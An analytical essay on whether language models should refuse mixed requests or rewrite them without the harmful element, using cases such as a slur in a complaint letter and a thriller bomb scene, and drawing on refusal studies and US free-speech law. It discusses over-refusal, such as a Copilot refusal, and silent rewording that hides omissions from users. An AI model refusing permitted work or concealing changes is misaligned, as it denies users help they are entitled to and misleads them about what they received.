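# Whether AI models should rephrase or refuse requests whose harmful element is non-essential

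## The request, the harmful element and the possible replies

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text on request. Developers train them to refuse requests for text that would hurt somebody. Some requests are entirely harmful, while others combine a legitimate task with a harmful element. A model can refuse the whole of a mixed request, or it can do the task and leave the harmful part out.

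Suppose a tenant wants a letter to her landlord about a neighbour who plays loud music past midnight. She gives the dates, asks for a firm tone and wants the letter to call the neighbour by an ethnic slur. One model answers, "I can't help with this request." Another writes the letter, with the dates, the hours and a demand that the landlord act, and adds underneath: "I left out the word you used for your neighbour. The complaint doesn't need it." Neither model writes the slur, but only the second gives the tenant a letter.

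### The harmful element and the user's aim

The slur is the harmful element of this request, meaning the part of the requested output that would do the harm. How a model should handle a harmful element depends a good deal on how the element relates to the user's goal.

A harmful element is non-essential if removing it leaves the user's legitimate aim substantially achieved. The tenant may find the cleaned-up letter less satisfying, but it will have the same effect on the landlord. An element is essential if the legitimate aim fails without it. A request has a harmful core if the user is after the harmful content itself and the legitimate material around it is cover.

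Five cases show the range:

- Case A is the landlord letter. The slur is non-essential.
- Case B is a campaign post. A volunteer has a real argument against a planned road and wants to add that a named official took a bribe, which the volunteer has made up. The argument about the road stands without the invention, so the accusation is non-essential.
- Case C is a thriller. A novelist asks for a scene in which a character builds a bomb, and wants the instructions to work. Readers have to believe in the danger, but they don't have to be able to repeat the build. The working instructions are non-essential.
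- Case D is a historical novel. The writer wants a line of dialogue in which a character uses a slur, because the slur shows the reader that he is a racist. Without it the character becomes somebody milder and the scene fails. The slur is essential.
- Case E is a request for the same instructions as in case C, with one line of story attached. Without the instructions, nothing remains that the user wanted. This is a harmful core.

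The harmful element can be the same word in cases A and D, and the same instructions in cases C and E. So the words alone don't determine how the element relates to the user's aim, and no list of banned terms could sort these cases correctly. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, counts it as a fault if the model judges a request harmful because of superficial features. But a model can read the request and still has to guess at the aim. The novelist in case C might be lying, and the user in case E might be a novelist who writes short prompts. Case B is also difficult because a model often can't tell an invented accusation from a true one, though the example assumes that the volunteer has admitted the invention.

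### The replies open to a model

Refusing and rewording are only two of the options. The table gives eight, each with a sample line written for case C.

| Reply | What the model does | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Gives everything the user asked for | "Here is the scene, with each step of the build." |
| Comply with a warning | Gives everything and adds a caution | "Here is the scene. The steps are real, so please don't try them." |
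| Ask a question | Holds off until the user says more | "Does the reader need to follow the build, or only to fear it?" |
| Open rewording | Does the task without the harmful element and tells the user so | "Here is the scene. I kept the build vague, so nothing in it would work." |
| Silent rewording | Does the task without the harmful element and does not tell the user | "Here is the scene." (The steps in it are vague.) |
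| Partial answer | Gives the safe part, or gives it only in general terms, and says what it withholds | "Here are notes on the room, the nerves and the clock. I won't give materials or steps." |
| Refusal with an alternative | Gives none of the requested help and suggests something else | "I can't write this scene. I could help with the one where the police find the flat." |
| Bare refusal | Gives none of the requested help and adds nothing | "I can't help with that." |

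A model can also explain why it is refusing without offering an alternative. All of these replies are refusals because the user gets none of the help they asked for, however polite the wording.

Some neighbouring rows are easy to confuse. A rewording finishes the task, so the novelist in case C has a scene to put in the book, whereas a partial answer leaves a marked gap. Silent rewording looks like compliance until the user reads closely, and perhaps even then. A warning removes nothing, so instructions work just as well with one attached. Warnings seem better suited to material that may upset the reader than to instructions.

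Researchers classify the replies differently, and their labels don't always mean the same thing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses five types: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to related information, partial compliance and full compliance. Its partial compliance is deliberately vague and contains no sign of refusal. This makes it closer to silent rewording than to a partial answer, because the user never learns that the model held something back. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first sorts replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. It classifies them by what they deliver, not what they claim to do, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. It then separates non-compliant replies that only offer an alternative from those that carry one out immediately.

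Li and colleagues also put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had another model, GPT-5.5, label the 3,200 results. About 77% were refusals, 17% complied fully and 4% complied in part. In most of the remainder, a safety filter blocked the exchange before the model replied. Of the refusals, 55% offered an alternative and 39% supplied one. The label for a supplied alternative is one of the less reliable ones. On a test set, GPT-5.5's labels matched those of human coders 83% of the time for supplied alternatives, compared with 95% for the basic sorting.

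Li and colleagues kept only prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and they filtered out harmless requests to rewrite a text. Most of the remaining prompts were probably closer to case E than to case A, and a model can rescue little from a request with a harmful core. The 4% therefore doesn't show that models hardly ever separate the harmless part of a request from the harmful part.

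### How a model comes to prefer one reply

Training largely determines which reply a model gives. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), an essay on AI refusals as a form of censorship, describes the two usual steps. Trainers first show the model sample requests with ideal answers. People or other models then rank pairs of possible replies to the same request, and the model shifts towards the kind of reply that ranks higher. If the ideal answer to every request containing a slur was "I can't help with that", the trained model will probably give the tenant the same answer. Developers can also train for something closer to rewording, as OpenAI does with safe completion, which trains a model to be as helpful as its safety rules allow.

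In the ranking step, a second program, called a reward model, often scores the replies. Zheng and colleagues tested five widely used reward models, plus GPT-4o as a judge, and found that partial compliance was often the lowest-rated way of declining. They think this partly explains why the nine chat models they studied seldom used it. The explanation is plausible, but the partially compliant replies in their study are deliberately vague and conceal the vagueness, so a low score for such a reply isn't obviously wrong. The result doesn't show how the same reward models would score a rewording that told the user what had changed.

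The developer's written rules, which underlie the training, don't all have the same force. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally comply when a user asks it to insult him. Under the written rules, the boundary in cases C and E is therefore fixed. The insult example doesn't settle case A, because the neighbour, unlike that user, hasn't agreed to be the target.

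Under Anthropic's rules, an operator, the business that has put the model into its own product, can change some defaults. For example, it can allow depictions of violence in an app for fiction writers. That permission would make it easier for a model to write the explosion in case C and the injuries after it, but it wouldn't plausibly cover instructions that work in real life.

Even so, a model may not reply as the rules describe. OpenAI says its models can depart from its rules because training can lag behind a rule change, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or fail to cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to wrong outputs in new situations. So when a model refuses to write the tenant's letter, the developer may or may not have wanted it to refuse.

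### The case for refusing and the case for rewording

Refusing is simpler than rewording because the model only has to decide whether the request is acceptable. To reword, it has to find the harmful element, work out what the user is after, write a replacement and remove all of the harm, and it can go wrong at each step. A bomb scene that is meant to be vague but still names the right materials has prevented nothing, and a refusal avoids this failure because it leaves the scene out entirely.

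Refusing can also be more predictable. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement in its models, but accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. It thinks rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences. A rule never to write certain content is very specific, and OpenAI notes that specific guidance reduces the variation between a model's answers to similar prompts. It also notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

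A refusal is also hard to misread. Someone told "I can't help with that" knows they haven't been helped, but someone given a silently reworded text may send it believing that it contains what they asked for. Rewording also replaces the user's words, which a refusal leaves alone, and a tenant could fairly object that she never asked for her words to be changed. The strength of that objection depends partly on whether the slur had any claim to protection. On Nicole Ramsoomair's account of parasitic speech, speech that depends on communication between thinkers without serving it has no such claim.

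In practice, refusals are less orderly than this. On the same 200 prompts, the share of replies that Li and colleagues coded as full or partial compliance ranged from 8% for one model to 38% for another, so a user can't predict much from the request alone. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the war on Gaza. Copilot declined and cited blocked content, without saying who had blocked it or why, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. This is one person's experience, and Copilot's refusal may have had a reason that nobody outside Microsoft can see. But the refusal looks like over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the model could have met without harm. It also shows the limit of "hard to misread", since El Touny knew that she had no summary but could not tell which rule Copilot had applied.

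The argument for rewording is that if the harmful element is non-essential and can be removed, rewording prevents the same harm as refusing, and the tenant still gets her letter. She can type the slur back in, but after a refusal she could write the whole letter herself, slur included. Rewording protects better in case C, because the novelist can't put back instructions he doesn't know. Anthropic's document treats failing to provide the letter as a real drawback. It says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and it lists failing to consider alternatives to an outright refusal as a form of overcaution.

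Users also seem to dislike refusals. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to act out an innocent or malicious motive and rate prepared chatbot replies. Participants rated direct refusals lowest. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much. This is decent evidence that people dislike being left with nothing, but it isn't evidence about safety, because participants rated full compliance highest even when their assigned motive was malicious. The study also doesn't show that people would be equally content if they were told that a reply left something out.

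Much of the disagreement is about how often a model will misjudge the aim of a request, and what happens when it does. If it mistakes case E for case C and writes the scene without the instructions, the person trying to get a recipe receives a page of fiction, and little is lost. If it mistakes case D for case A, it gives the historical novelist a bigot who speaks politely, which makes the writing worse. The novelist can at least argue for putting the word back if the model says what it removed.

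## Testing whether the user's aim needs the harmful element

A model that rewords the tenant's letter in case A and leaves the novelist's dialogue alone in case D has judged that one aim survives without the slur and the other doesn't. It can reach that judgement in five steps:

1. State the user's aim in one sentence, without mentioning the harmful element.
2. Mark the element that would do the harm, and nothing else.
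3. Imagine the best version of the output without that element.
4. Ask whether the user would still have what they came for.
5. If the answer turns on a fact the model doesn't know, ask the user.

Stating the aim is the hardest part, because every request can be described in several ways. If the tenant's aim is "to send a letter that calls my neighbour this word", the slur is essential by definition, and the same approach would make any requested harmful element essential. If her aim is "to express myself", almost nothing is essential. The model can avoid the first mistake by leaving the harmful element out of its statement of the aim, and the second by considering whether the user would recognise that statement as theirs. The tenant would presumably accept "to get my landlord to stop the noise".

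Step 2 should mark only the harmful details. In the thriller, the materials, the quantities and the order of assembly would do the harm, while the word "bomb" and the character's shaking hands are harmless. A model that marks the whole scene will conclude that the novelist needs it, and will probably refuse. Step 3 requires a properly written substitute, because any text looks worse with a passage missing.

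A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the model's reply. Suppose the tenant wants to vent her anger and will never send the letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* notes that people plausibly have an interest in writing things nobody else will read, such as a diary, and an unsent letter does the neighbour little harm, so it is useful to ask her whether she plans to send it. Asking the user in case C whether he is a novelist is less useful, because the model can't check the answer and shouldn't supply working instructions either way.

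### The five cases

| Case | Aim in one sentence | Harmful element | Output without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, landlord letter | Get the landlord to stop the noise | The slur | A firm letter with dates and hours | Non-essential |
| B, campaign post | Persuade residents that the road is a bad idea | The invented bribe | The argument about the road | Non-essential |
| C, thriller | Make readers believe in the danger | Materials, quantities, order of assembly | A tense scene with a vague build | Non-essential |
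| D, historical novel | Show through his own speech that the character is a racist | The slur | A milder man, or a narrator who mentions "an ugly word" | Essential |
| E, instructions with a line of story | None that accounts for the request | The instructions | One line of story | Harmful core |

Case B is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the sentence about the bribe may well be the most persuasive one in the post, and the volunteer loses something without it. But that advantage would come from deceiving his readers, so it isn't part of a legitimate aim. Step 4 has to disregard anything the user would gain through the harm itself. Similarly, the tenant may hope that the landlord shows her letter to the neighbour and the slur hurts him, but that doesn't make the slur essential to a complaint about noise.

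In Case D, the scene needs the slur because the reader is supposed to hear the man say it, and a narrator who covers the word makes him easier to forgive. A different book might not need it. Novelists do write that a character said something unrepeatable, and readers accept this. A model has to consider the line's purpose in the particular scene, because a general view about slurs in fiction can't settle the question.

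A useful reverse check for case E is to remove the legitimate material and see what the request loses. The user in case E would still get everything he asked for without the line of story, whereas the novelist in case C would be left with instructions and no chapter.

A model should withhold some harmful content even when the user's aim requires it. For example, a chemist might need to synthesize a nerve agent for a respectable purpose, and the model should still withhold the synthesis. The five steps establish whether rewording can work. If it can't, the model still has to decide whether the harm is bad enough to justify withholding something the user needs.

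### Insults and strong language

American judges have sorted speech in a similar way when applying the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Their decisions limit what governments may do and don't oblige a chatbot to write anything. But the judges worked on real texts, and some of the reasons they gave expose weak points in the five steps.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942) concerned a man who insulted a police officer in the street. According to Teaching American History's *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire*, police had removed Chaplinsky from the scene for his own protection. He called the officer a "damned Fascist" and a racketeer, and said the whole government of Rochester were fascists or agents of fascists. New Hampshire convicted him under a law against addressing offensive words to people in public. The state's courts had narrowed the law to words likely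 to provoke the person addressed to violence.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that such insults are "no essential part of any exposition of ideas", and that the public interest in order and morality clearly outweighs any benefit from them. The first claim is about necessity and the second is about value, so a person could accept one without the other.

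The five steps give a less clear result for Chaplinsky's outburst than Murphy's sentence implies. If Chaplinsky's aim was to accuse the town government of tyranny, he could have dropped "damned" and kept the accusation. "Fascist" is harder to drop, because in 1942 it was both an insult and a political claim. Murphy ruled on the class of words these belonged to, so he didn't have to ask how much of the accusation Chaplinsky could have made in calmer language. The Court also saw no constitutional problem in the trial court's refusal to hear evidence on whether the remarks were true, but for a model handling case B, the truth of the accusation matters most.

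One restriction on this kind of ruling also makes sense for AI models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widely held view that a government may not ban even speech of little value selectively by viewpoint, for example by punishing fighting words only when left-wing activists use them. A model could make the same mistake by removing insults from one party's campaign posts and leaving them in the other's. Each edit might pass the five steps on its own, so nobody would notice the bias without comparing the two sets of posts.

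In April 1968, during the protests against the Vietnam War, Paul Robert Cohen went to a Los Angeles courthouse with "Fuck the Draft" written on his jacket. A court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace by offensive conduct, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Cohen v. California* (1971). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Cohen v. California (1971)* summarizes Justice John Marshall Harlan's majority opinion. Harlan found that the slogan wasn't obscene, because it wasn't erotic, and wasn't a fighting word, because Cohen hadn't aimed it at anyone in particular. He also thought that officials had no principled way to separate acceptable from unacceptable vulgarity, and he warned that a government could censor words as a cover for banning unpopular views.

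His opinion is also the best-known legal statement of the idea that words do more than carry information. CUNY's *Case Summary Cohen v. California* describes the Court as protecting the emotive element of speech as well as the cognitive one. A study guide, PastPaperHero's *Cohen v. California, 403 U.S. 15 (1971)*, concludes that banning particular words risks suppressing ideas. "I oppose the draft" would state Cohen's position on conscription but leave out his contempt for it. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, called the jacket an "absurd and immature antic", more conduct than speech, and thought it fell within the fighting-words exception.

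Harlan's point means that in step 4 a model should compare the force of the two versions as well as their information, because a polite version doesn't meet the request of a user who asked for fury. If somebody asks a model to design Cohen's jacket, the model should probably keep the swear word. It may not even reach step 4, because the word offends some people but attacks nobody, so the model would find no harmful element to remove in step 2.

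This doesn't make the slur in case A necessary. The tenant is angry about music past midnight, and her letter can be as angry about that as she likes. The slur expresses contempt for the neighbour's ethnicity, which has no bearing on the noise. A good rewording would drop the slur but keep the angry tone, which she is entitled to.

### Intertwined or merely combined

Step 2 works only if a model can pick out one part of a text and judge it separately. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina, Inc.* (1988) contains a strong argument against doing this.

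North Carolina had found that its largest professional fundraisers were keeping well over half of what they collected for charities. It required them to tell each potential donor, before asking for money, what percentage of the past year's collections had reached the charities. The state argued that this requirement regulated only commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection. The Court struck it down. The majority reasoned that even if a statement about the fundraiser's share is commercial on its own, it stops being commercial when it is "inextricably intertwined" with a charity's appeal. Applying one test to one phrase and another test to the next would be "both artificial and impractical".

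A year later the Court was willing to separate a sales pitch from the educational talk mixed with it. The State University of New York barred private businesses from operating on its premises. American Future Systems sold housewares at parties in student rooms, where its representatives also talked about managing money and running a home. According to the trial court's account in vLex's *Fox v. Bd. of Trustees of State University of NY*, staff at the Cortland campus told one representative to leave in October 1982, and the next day campus police arrested the company's regional director when she refused to go. Students sued, claiming among other things that the educational part made the parties more than a sales pitch.

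In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of State University of New York v. Fox* (1989), the majority rejected that claim and treated the parties as commercial speech. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that people can sell housewares without teaching home economics, and vice versa. North Carolina law, by contrast, had required speakers to combine the two kinds of speech.

Scalia's reasoning suggests checking step 3 by trying each part alone. In case B, the argument about the road works without the bribe, and the volunteer could have made up the bribe without mentioning the road, so he has merely combined two separate things. In case D, the line of dialogue can't be separated from the slur, because the line reveals the man through the word he chooses.

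Two parts of a request can also depend on each other in practice even when they don't logically. In *Riley*, the justices repeated an earlier observation that charities' information and advocacy would probably stop without requests for money. A charity could in theory campaign without fundraising, but it couldn't pay for the campaign. Similarly, a leaflet for people who use drugs could warn about overdose without naming any doses, but readers might throw it away as useless, and then the warning would fail too. A model that checks only whether the text still makes sense without the harmful element will miss this kind of dependence.

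The fundraisers' whole speech received full legal protection because its parts were entangled, but entanglement can require a model to withhold the whole text. If every step of a chemistry tutorial is a step towards a weapon, no safe version can teach the same procedure, so the model has to choose between a partial answer and a refusal.

*Riley* is also relevant to warnings, because the justices held that forcing a speaker to add a statement alters the speech, just as forcing silence does. They pointed out that an unfavourable percentage might be the last thing a fundraiser said before the donor closed the door. A safety notice in the middle of the novelist's scene would similarly damage it, even though the model had removed nothing. The model can avoid this by putting the notice below the scene and addressing it to the novelist.

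### Worthy material attached as cover

In case E the user attaches a line of story to a request for bomb instructions. Publishers accused of obscenity have sometimes faced a similar suspicion, that they added respectable material to sell the rest.

Kois, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), published an underground newspaper called *Kaleidoscope*. In May 1968 it ran a story about the arrest of one of its photographers for possessing obscene material. The story included two fairly small pictures of a nude couple embracing and described them as similar to the ones police had seized. A later issue carried a two-page spread of eleven poems, one of them a frank account of sex. Wisconsin convicted Kois on two counts and gave him a one-year sentence and a $1,000 fine for each, with the sentences to run consecutively.

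The Supreme Court reversed both convictions. It accepted that adding respectable material doesn't save an obscene work, such as a book with a quotation from Voltaire at the front. But it didn't think the article was a "mere vehicle" for the pictures, which were "rationally related" to its account of the arrest. The Constitution clearly protected the article itself. The justices hinted that the poem wasn't very good, but it appeared among ten others and had some of the marks of an attempt at serious art.

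"Rationally related" is a much easier standard to meet than "essential". *Kaleidoscope* could have described the photographs in a sentence and its readers would still have understood the arrest, so the pictures might well be non-essential under the five steps. The Court didn't require the pictures to be essential, and a model arguably shouldn't require that of material whose main fault is that it offends people. If a journalist wants to include a crude picture or phrase, relevance to the story seems enough. The stricter standard makes more sense when the element would injure somebody, as the bomb instructions would.

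In *Miller v. California*, decided a year after *Kois*, the defendant had mailed sexually explicit material to people who hadn't asked for it, according to EBSCO's *Miller v. California*. The Supreme Court adopted a new test for obscenity by five votes to four. Under the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California*, a state may regulate a work if, as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct specified by state law, and if, as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The majority declined to adopt an alternative test that asked whether a work was "utterly without redeeming social value", according to *Miller v. California*. Under that alternative, a small amount of worthwhile material might have been enough to protect a work.

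This fits case E well. One line of story no more redeems the bomb instructions than the Voltaire quotation redeems the obscene book, and a model is right to ignore it. But judging the work as a whole would go badly wrong in case C. A superb thriller with four pages of working instructions has serious literary value, but a reader could still use those pages to build the bomb. A model therefore has to consider what the instructions contribute to the book, and it is in a better position to act on the answer than a court is. The judges in *Kois* were dealing with a newspaper already in print and could only uphold or reverse the convictions, whereas a model can still write the scene without the instructions.

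### Whether a moderate version says the same thing

Every rewording depends on the assumption that milder text can achieve the user's aim. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends a version of this assumption for hate speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among scholars who think governments may restrict such speech because of the harm it does, even when it expresses sincere political views.

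In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron argues that many hate-speech laws restrict how people express a view but leave them a lawful way to express something close to its content. British law on stirring up racial hatred, for instance, applies to threatening, abusive or insulting material. Someone who wants less immigration can argue for it in a newspaper column, but risks prosecution for handing out leaflets that portray immigrants as vermin. Waldron is partly answering Ronald Dworkin, who thought that a state weakens its authority to impose laws on people if it silences them in the public debate over those laws. Waldron thinks that if the moderate column stays legal, the leaflet writer loses much less of his say in that debate than Dworkin feared.

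The obvious objection is that the column and the leaflet are different messages. "Immigration is too high" is a claim about policy, while the leaflet calls certain people vermin. Harlan's point about emotive force supports this objection, but a version that is harder to answer doesn't rely on emotion. A polite text that doesn't convey that these people are vermin isn't equivalent to the leaflet, and one that does may threaten their standing in society as much as the leaflet does, or more, since respectable readers will take it seriously.

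I think the objection succeeds against anyone who claims that rewording preserves the whole message. It is weaker against the five steps, which require only that rewording preserve the legitimate aim. Removing the slur from the tenant's letter changes the message, since she no longer tells the landlord what she thinks of her neighbour's ethnicity, but she still tells him about the noise.

The objection does show how a model can reword badly. Suppose a user asks for a post arguing that his town should take fewer immigrants, and wants it to call them parasites. A model could replace "parasites" with "a population that consumes without contributing". This would remove the offensive word but keep the accusation, and the post might persuade more people. In step 2, the model should mark the claim that immigrants are parasites, however it is worded. An honest rewording would argue from housing,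 school places or wages. If the user replies that this misses his point, he wanted the contempt itself, and the model can decline to write it.

### When the offensive wording is the point

Some users want a text that reports or examines offensive words, and removing all of those words would often ruin it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and mentioning a slur to report what somebody else said isn't in itself an insult. People can also use a slur without hostility, as the Asian American members of the Slants did when they chose their band's name.

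Whether a quotation needs its offensive words depends on how exact the report has to be. A journalist summarising an employment tribunal for a general audience can usually write that a manager used a racial slur, or print the first letter and dashes. A lawyer preparing the record for an appeal needs the word itself, because the appeal may depend on which word was used. The request often makes clear how exact the report must be, and if it doesn't, the model has good reason to ask.

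Translation leaves even less room for rephrasing. Suppose a woman asks a model to translate a message she received in a language she can't read. If the model tones down a threat in the message, she may misjudge the danger she is in, and she can't notice the change. She wants to know what the sender wrote, so his abuse is essential to the translation. If she instead wants her own abusive message translated for her neighbour, the request is much closer to case A, even though it is also a translation.

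Testimony is similar to quotation, except that the speaker is usually the person the words hurt. A woman writing a statement about an abusive partner may need to record exactly what he called her and what he threatened to do. "He used inappropriate language" could describe almost anything, and an investigator would have to ask her again. It would also be odd to refuse her request or soften her account to protect people from words that were said to her.

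Satire is harder to judge because the satirist produces new offensive material. A sketch might give a bigoted politician a speech and exaggerate it until the audience laughs at him. Without the bigotry, there would be nothing to exaggerate. But someone who wants the speech for its own sake can also call it satire. The reverse check from case E helps here. If the model removes everything that marks the text as satire and the speech would still please the politician's supporters just as much, the satire was contributing very little. It also helps to name the target when stating the aim, because ridiculing the politician calls for a different sketch than ridiculing an ethnic group.

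Scholars often need offensive material as evidence. A linguist compiling a history of slurs has to list them, and a historian of propaganda has to quote it. Neither normally needs the model to invent more. The historian can't learn what propagandists wrote in the 1930s from a newly written leaflet, so the new leaflet is non-essential. Some researchers do need invented material, such as hateful posts to test a program that detects them.

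A bomb recipe works just as well in quotation marks, in translation or in a footnote. The distinction between using and mentioning words helps when the harm comes from addressing or insulting somebody, but not when the reader can carry out what the text describes.

### Who decides what is essential

*Riley* provides a strong presumption in the user's favor. North Carolina had also limited the fees that fundraisers could charge, arguing in part that charities needed protection from bad bargains. The Court replied that speakers, not the government, are presumed to know best what they want to say and how to say it. The charities evidently agreed, since almost 60 of them, besides those that had brought the case, took a position before the Court, and all opposed the state. The state's lawyers could only suggest that the charities had misunderstood a law meant to help them.

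A model that tells a novelist what his scene needs can make the same mistake. It can also misjudge what the user is trying to do. Lawyers and judges have treated Cohen's jacket as a classic piece of political expression, but Freedom Forum's *Paul Robert Cohen and “His” Famous Free Speech Case* includes the remark "I wasn't trying to make a political statement", apparently from Cohen himself. He said he had fought the conviction because he didn't want to spend 30 days in jail.

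But the user can't decide everything, because the user in case E will say that the instructions are essential. It seems better to treat the user as the authority on the aim, unless something in the request contradicts what they say. The model has to judge the harm, since it is being asked to write the text and the people who might get hurt aren't in the conversation. Both the user's view and the model's judgment count in deciding whether the aim needs the element. A novelist's opinion about his own scene is good evidence, though he may not have considered how little detail a frightened reader takes in.

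One way to handle the middle question is to ask what a sensible outsider would think. American courts do something similar in obscenity cases. EBSCO's *Miller v. California and Paris Adult Theatre v. Slaton* notes that since *Pope v. Illinois* in 1987 they have measured a work's serious value by the perceptions of "a reasonable person". For case C, the equivalent would be someone who reads and likes thrillers. This makes the judgement depend less on the model's own taste, but not objective. Justice William O. Douglas complained in *Kois* that "highly subjective inquiries" of this kind can't produce a predictable rule, and two models could easily disagree about case D. The unpredictability is easier to accept here because a wrong answer means the novelist loses a line of dialogue, whereas Kois could have spent two years in prison.

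When the user and the model still disagree, the right response depends on who would be harmed. If the model has softened the racist's dialogue in case D and the writer says the scene no longer works, the model should put the word back, because the worst likely outcome is an unpleasant word in a novel. If the tenant in case A insists that the slur is the whole point, her aim has changed from stopping the noise to insulting her neighbour, who would be harmed. The model can leave the slur out of the letter.

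The novelist in case C may have a better argument if he says, perhaps correctly, that his readers are engineers who will spot a fake. The model should still withhold the working steps and say that it is doing so for safety. Telling him that the scene reads better without them would present a safety decision as literary advice and invite him to argue about the writing, when no such argument could change the answer.

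## The account of parasitic speech

Justice Murphy's opinion in *Chaplinsky* left insults unprotected without explaining what makes speech worth protecting. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers an explanation that starts from how people think. Nicole Ramsoomair, in *Uneven Epithets* (2019), uses it to argue that some derogatory speech has no claim to legal protection, because speakers can communicate what they mean without it.

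### Speech as part of thinking

In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), Shiffrin argues that the central purpose of free speech is to protect freedom of thought. She starts from the thinker, who is both a speaker wanting to express herself and a listener wanting access to other people's ideas. Other theories often start from the speaker or the listener alone.

In her view, a thinker has an interest in knowing the truth about herself and her surroundings, using her imagination, becoming a distinct individual, acting morally and having others recognise her for who she is. She needs speech for all of this. People can't see into each other's minds, and behaviour gives only a rough idea of what somebody thinks. Many thoughts take shape only when she says them or writes them down, and she can't decide whether she believes them until then. She also needs other people's reactions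 to find out where she is wrong, and they can't react usefully unless they know precisely what she thinks.

Shiffrin supports this with evidence from solitary confinement, where many prisoners hallucinate, become paranoid or lose their grip on reality. Other prisoners also have little control over their lives but don't deteriorate as badly, so she attributes much of the damage to the lack of regular conversation. She thinks substantial restrictions on expression lie on the same spectrum as solitary confinement. This is good evidence that people need to talk to each other, but it doesn't show much about what a person loses when she has to give up one word.

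On this theory, a diary, a melody and a political speech all deserve equally basic protection, because each puts somebody's thoughts into a form that the thinker and others can examine. Shiffrin rejects the idea that Stravinsky's right to compose depends on whether his music makes people better democratic citizens. An obvious objection is that her theory doesn't explain why legal systems tend to protect political debate more strongly than gossip. She replies that she wants to establish which protections are justifiable, not to describe existing law.

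Shiffrin gives weaker protection to advertising and to speech by businesses other than the press. An advertisement for a soft drink doesn't directly reveal what any individual thinks. Competition also pushes companies to say whatever sells, so listeners have less reason to presume that the message is sincere. She doesn't object to persuasion as such, since campaigners also try to change minds, and she accepts that some people in business say what they believe. But she thinks governments may often regulate commercial speech as part of their economic policy, provided their reasons are consistent with valuing free thought. In *Seana Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Freedom of Speech*, a largely favourable response, Blasi (2011) tentatively suggests that her theory casts doubt on *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporations to spend money on election messages.

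Shiffrin is more generous towards insults, which she contrasts with punches. Adding "maybe" to a claim makes it less of a claim, but nobody can qualify a punch that way. Speech usually leaves people room to try out an idea and then revise or withdraw it. She admits that a person can sometimes humiliate somebody just by saying something. According to Ramsoomair, Shiffrin suggested in a reply to critics that face-to-face hate speech might lose its protection if it stops listeners from thinking responsibly, but she didn't commit to this.

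### Ramsoomair's two conditions

Ramsoomair turns Shiffrin's treatment of commercial speech into a general test. A government may regulate speech if two conditions both hold:

1. The speech lacks communicative value. It doesn't help the speaker, as a thinker, to express thoughts and test them against other people's responses.
2. The speech changes the environment in which people talk, in a way that harms others as thinkers.

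The idea of parasitic speech belongs to the first condition. Ramsoomair calls derogatory speech parasitic if it "does not play an essential role in achieving what the speaker intends to communicate". A campaign speech can have great value as a whole and still contain a parasitic slur. She builds on Shiffrin's remark that a law against violence doesn't prevent an angry man from saying he is angry. Similarly, somebody who gives up a slur can still make his point, so regulation would require him to reword his speech, not keep silent. The new version might be longer or clumsier, but she doesn't think a thinker has a right to be succinct.

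The second condition depends on a longer argument. Ramsoomair takes the first step from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, who argues that a remark can change the unwritten rules of a conversation. If one parent mentions her children, for example, the other can start talking about his. In the same way, using a slur makes it more acceptable to repeat the slur and to rely on the stereotypes attached to it. The speaker needs no special authority and may not intend this effect.

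The next step in the argument comes from Miranda Fricker's work on credibility. People rarely have time to find out whether a stranger is trustworthy, so they rely partly on stereotypes. If slurs spread a stereotype that makes a group seem less credible, listeners will take its members less seriously. Everyone sometimes fails to persuade others, but members of this group will fail more often because of who they are. They will therefore find it harder to get the responses that, on Shiffrin's theory, people need to think well. Ramsoomair calls this an asymmetrical burden.

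Ramsoomair narrows the second condition by content and magnitude. Content means the kind of group that the speech stigmatises. In her view, regulation should focus on categories such as race, gender, class and sexual orientation, because stereotypes about these affect a person in every part of life. A stereotype about continental philosophers may be a nuisance in a department full of analytic ones, but it has little effect elsewhere. Magnitude means the scale of the effect. Yelling "Leave me alone!" at a friend closes off a conversation but does little to public discussion, and she thinks private conversations are generally an unlikely target for regulation.

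### The Slants and the Redskins

Simon Tam, the frontman of an Asian American rock band, named it The Slants because children had pulled their eyes back to mock people like him, and he wanted to turn the insult into a point of pride. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office refused to register the name, citing a clause in the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, against trademarks that disparage people.

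In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled for the band. As Ramsoomair describes the decision, the clause discriminated by viewpoint because it allowed neutral and flattering names but barred derogatory ones. The trademark office had used the same clause against Washington's football team, then called the Redskins, and in early 2018 a court vacated the judgment against the team because of *Tam*. The law therefore ended up treating the two names alike. Ramsoomair agrees with the result for the band but thinks a good theory of free speech would distinguish between the two names.

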